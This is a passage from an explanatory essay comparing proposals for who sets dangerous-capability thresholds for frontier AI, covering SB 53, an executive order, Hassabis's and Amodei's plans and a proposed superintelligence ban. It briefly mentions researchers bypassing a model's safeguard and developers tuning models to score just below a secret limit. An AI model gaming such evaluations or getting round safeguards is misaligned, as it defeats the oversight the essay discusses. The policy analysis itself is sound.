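In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose that Congress itself set one threshold. The bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. This threshold is a red line because no safeguard would make such a system legal. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level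 agency, had rules and a review process in place. The sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

The table judges the arrangements by what their texts provide. It leaves out OpenAI's statement, which does not name anyone to decide for society.

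| Arrangement | Published reasons | Independence from developers | Expertise | Appeal | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the EU Code | Partly, in company frameworks | None in setting the value | High | Little for outsiders | By the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | None required | High | High for hacking | None provided | By the agencies |
| Hassabis | Not specified | Partial | High, if well funded | Not specified | Regularly, by the standards body |
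| Amodei | Test summaries | Fairly high | From outside evaluators | Some protection against arbitrary decisions | By Congress or an agency |
| Sanders and Casar | Debate in Congress | High | Left mostly to the new regulator | Not specified | By Congress for the ban |

### Can a secret threshold be justified?

Respondents to the 2024 survey agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56). Outsiders can't do that under Executive Order 14409 if they don't know what the threshold is. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the whole framework secret.

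One reason for some secrecy is that someone who knew which hacking abilities worried the NSA might infer where American systems are weak. Another is that a developer that knew the details might adjust its model to score just below the limit. The IRS keeps secret the formula it uses to choose which tax returns to audit. Taxpayers can accept this because the formula only decides whose returns are examined. A secret tax rate would be much harder to accept, since nobody could check whether they owed the money.

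The order's threshold formally resembles the audit formula, because crossing it leads only to a voluntary review, but in practice developers may not feel free to refuse. TechCentral reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Secretary put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls a few days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified security flaws in a codebase. Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide, for 19 days by De Mooy's count.

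The government used a separate legal power for the shutdown, not the order. But it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the two interventions together as a "de facto" licensing scheme. A company that has seen a rival's models shut down has a good reason to volunteer for review.

Anthropic objected that less capable models from its rivals could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the government was treating similar risks differently. A published threshold would have let outsiders test the objection by giving the rival models the same task. Without a published threshold, a developer can't show that an official has held it to a stricter limit than its competitors.

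A secret threshold can still be correct. If only one value is right, the NSA may have found it, and a judge or congressional committee with security clearance could check the agency's reasoning on the public's behalf. Checking is harder if a range of values is defensible, because the reviewer would have to examine why officials chose one value from that range as well as the technical evidence. The people affected can't see whether that choice reflected concern for their safety or pressure from a developer.

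Secrecy also affects developers and the public differently. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so a company may learn why its model is covered. People who would suffer if the threshold were too lax have no such channel and would not know they had grounds to complain.

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but wants the government to publish what triggers a review and how strong the evidence has to be. American export rules have worked this way for decades. They state the key length above which encryption products fall under the rules, while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. Schools similarly publish the pass mark for an exam but not the questions. A developer could still aim to score just below a published mark, but would struggle to do so reliably without seeing the test.

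This compromise gives people a value they can dispute but does not justify it, so the government would also have to give its reasons for the value. De Mooy asks for written reasons for every decision, yearly statistics on reviews, and prompt public notice when a review leads to a restriction. But she says the administration has reportedly told its AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments.

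### Conflicts of interest in industry and government

A developer that sets its own threshold has a conflict of interest, which SB 53 and the EU Code rely on publicity and supervision to limit. Supervisors can more easily catch a company that ignores its own threshold than one that chose a lax threshold and follows it. But a company can tighten or extend its own system without waiting for anyone else, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026 when it updated its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) with levels for less extreme risks.

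Hassabis's standards body would take the choice of threshold away from individual companies, but the industry would pay for most of its work. That need not make the body dependent on those companies. Fees from companies pay for nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, and companies can't withhold them when they dislike a decision. Voluntary funding is riskier. If five developers each gave $100 million a year, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget.

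A large company might welcome a threshold low enough to cover its smaller rivals, because complying would take a larger share of their revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, but the exemption protects them only while the body keeps the threshold high enough. The leading developers would help design the first tests, so they would have some influence over who has to take them.

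Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments appear to act. TechCentral reports that he also doubts voluntary standards, because comparable international bodies worked only when breaking their rules carried real penalties. Hassabis's plan to make the tests compulsory later would address Wheeler's doubts about voluntary standards, but not his objection to a process limited to companies.

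An agency with legal powers can also become too close to the companies it regulates. Amodei's model for such an agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground aircraft. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency can make only limited use of its power to block a product if it depends on the manufacturer to tell it how dangerous the product is.

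Outside evaluators would reduce this dependence, but it matters who hires them. Under the bill Anthropic published with Amodei's essay, developers would hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, according to Quartz (2026). An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset its client. Having the regulator assign evaluators while developers still pay them would remove much of that pressure.

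Governments have their own interests. The NSA collects foreign intelligence partly by breaking into computer systems, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. Officials could also punish a company for political reasons. After the June shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, called export controls "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that became inconvenient.

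Amodei's answer is to restrict the blocking power to his four dangers and add protections against favouritism. An official who wanted to punish a company would then at least have to claim that its model was dangerous in one of these ways. But the official would still have a lot of discretion over what counts as "unacceptable". A published number, fixed before anyone knows which company will cross it, would leave much less. People who worry mainly about government power therefore have a reason to want exact thresholds, even if they would set them higher than people who worry mainly about AI.

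### Appeal and revision

An appeal lets someone test whether the decision-maker followed the rules and considered the evidence. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Although the review is voluntary, a developer that feels it can't refuse still needs a way to appeal. De Mooy proposes an appeal to a different government authority. Similarly, a broker punished by FINRA, which Hassabis uses as a model, can already appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court.

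These appeals would help developers more than the public. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties when a large developer breaks the rules, and a developer that follows its own lax threshold may not have broken any. Californians who think a threshold is too high can criticise it but can't make anyone reconsider. A more balanced arrangement would let both companies and outside groups challenge a threshold, as environmental and health groups can challenge the EPA's pollution limits.

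The rule for missed deadlines can matter as much as the threshold. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This protects developers from endless delay, but it also lets them release a model while officials are still unsure whether it is safe. Suppose officials still see a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous when the period ends. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth adding at 10 per cent, so releasing the model with extra safeguards would be a better default than releasing it without them.

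Revising thresholds quickly can weaken outside control over them. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter, which suits a technology that changes this quickly, but few outsiders could follow so many changes. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without outside approval, though it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

The ban that Sanders and Casar propose would be permanent unless Congress amended it. Supporters see that as an advantage because a company could not loosen the threshold when it became inconvenient. But permanence would be a serious problem if the threshold were in the wrong place, and the vague wording makes that possible. Depending on how broad a "broad range" of tasks has to be, the definition might already cover some existing systems or might not apply until an AI could do nearly everything. The court or new regulator that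 interpreted the phrase would in effect choose the threshold instead of Congress.

### States and other countries

A federal minimum that states may exceed would let states choose different levels of caution. But a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state could end up setting the threshold for the whole country. Suppose the federal threshold is three times the normal rate of progress, and ten large states each independently pick a threshold between 1.5 and 3 times that rate at random, with every value equally likely. The strictest of the ten would be about 1.64 on average, although most of the states preferred something higher.

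Supporters of state laws can argue that it is sensible to err on the strict side when being too lenient could be catastrophic. Opponents can reply that California's voters have no mandate to decide for Texas. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, all want the United States to set the terms, rather than individual states or rival countries. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a draft bill in October that would have overridden some state AI laws. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call a month later to leave states largely free to go further.

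LawAI prefers that Congress settle the matter by statute. It praises a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as the best federal attempt so far to deal with the risks openly and with democratic legitimacy. But before the draft passes, LawAI wants it changed to override fewer state laws and give federal authorities somewhat more power. According to De Mooy, the draft uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. If Congress passed it, that threshold, unlike the NSA's, would have been chosen in public by elected politicians.

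Even a decision by Congress would leave out most of the people it affected. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan gives no African government, including South Africa's, a say in a body that could determine which models reach their markets. Hassabis hopes that an American framework will lead to international standards. The bill from Sanders and Casar would direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In both cases, other countries would join the discussion after Americans had proposed a threshold.

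The argument against letting companies choose their own thresholds also applies to national governments. If the United States chose a lax threshold, it would receive much of the industry's profit and tax revenue while people abroad bore part of the risk. Its government would be accountable to American voters, but not to a patient in Johannesburg whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack.
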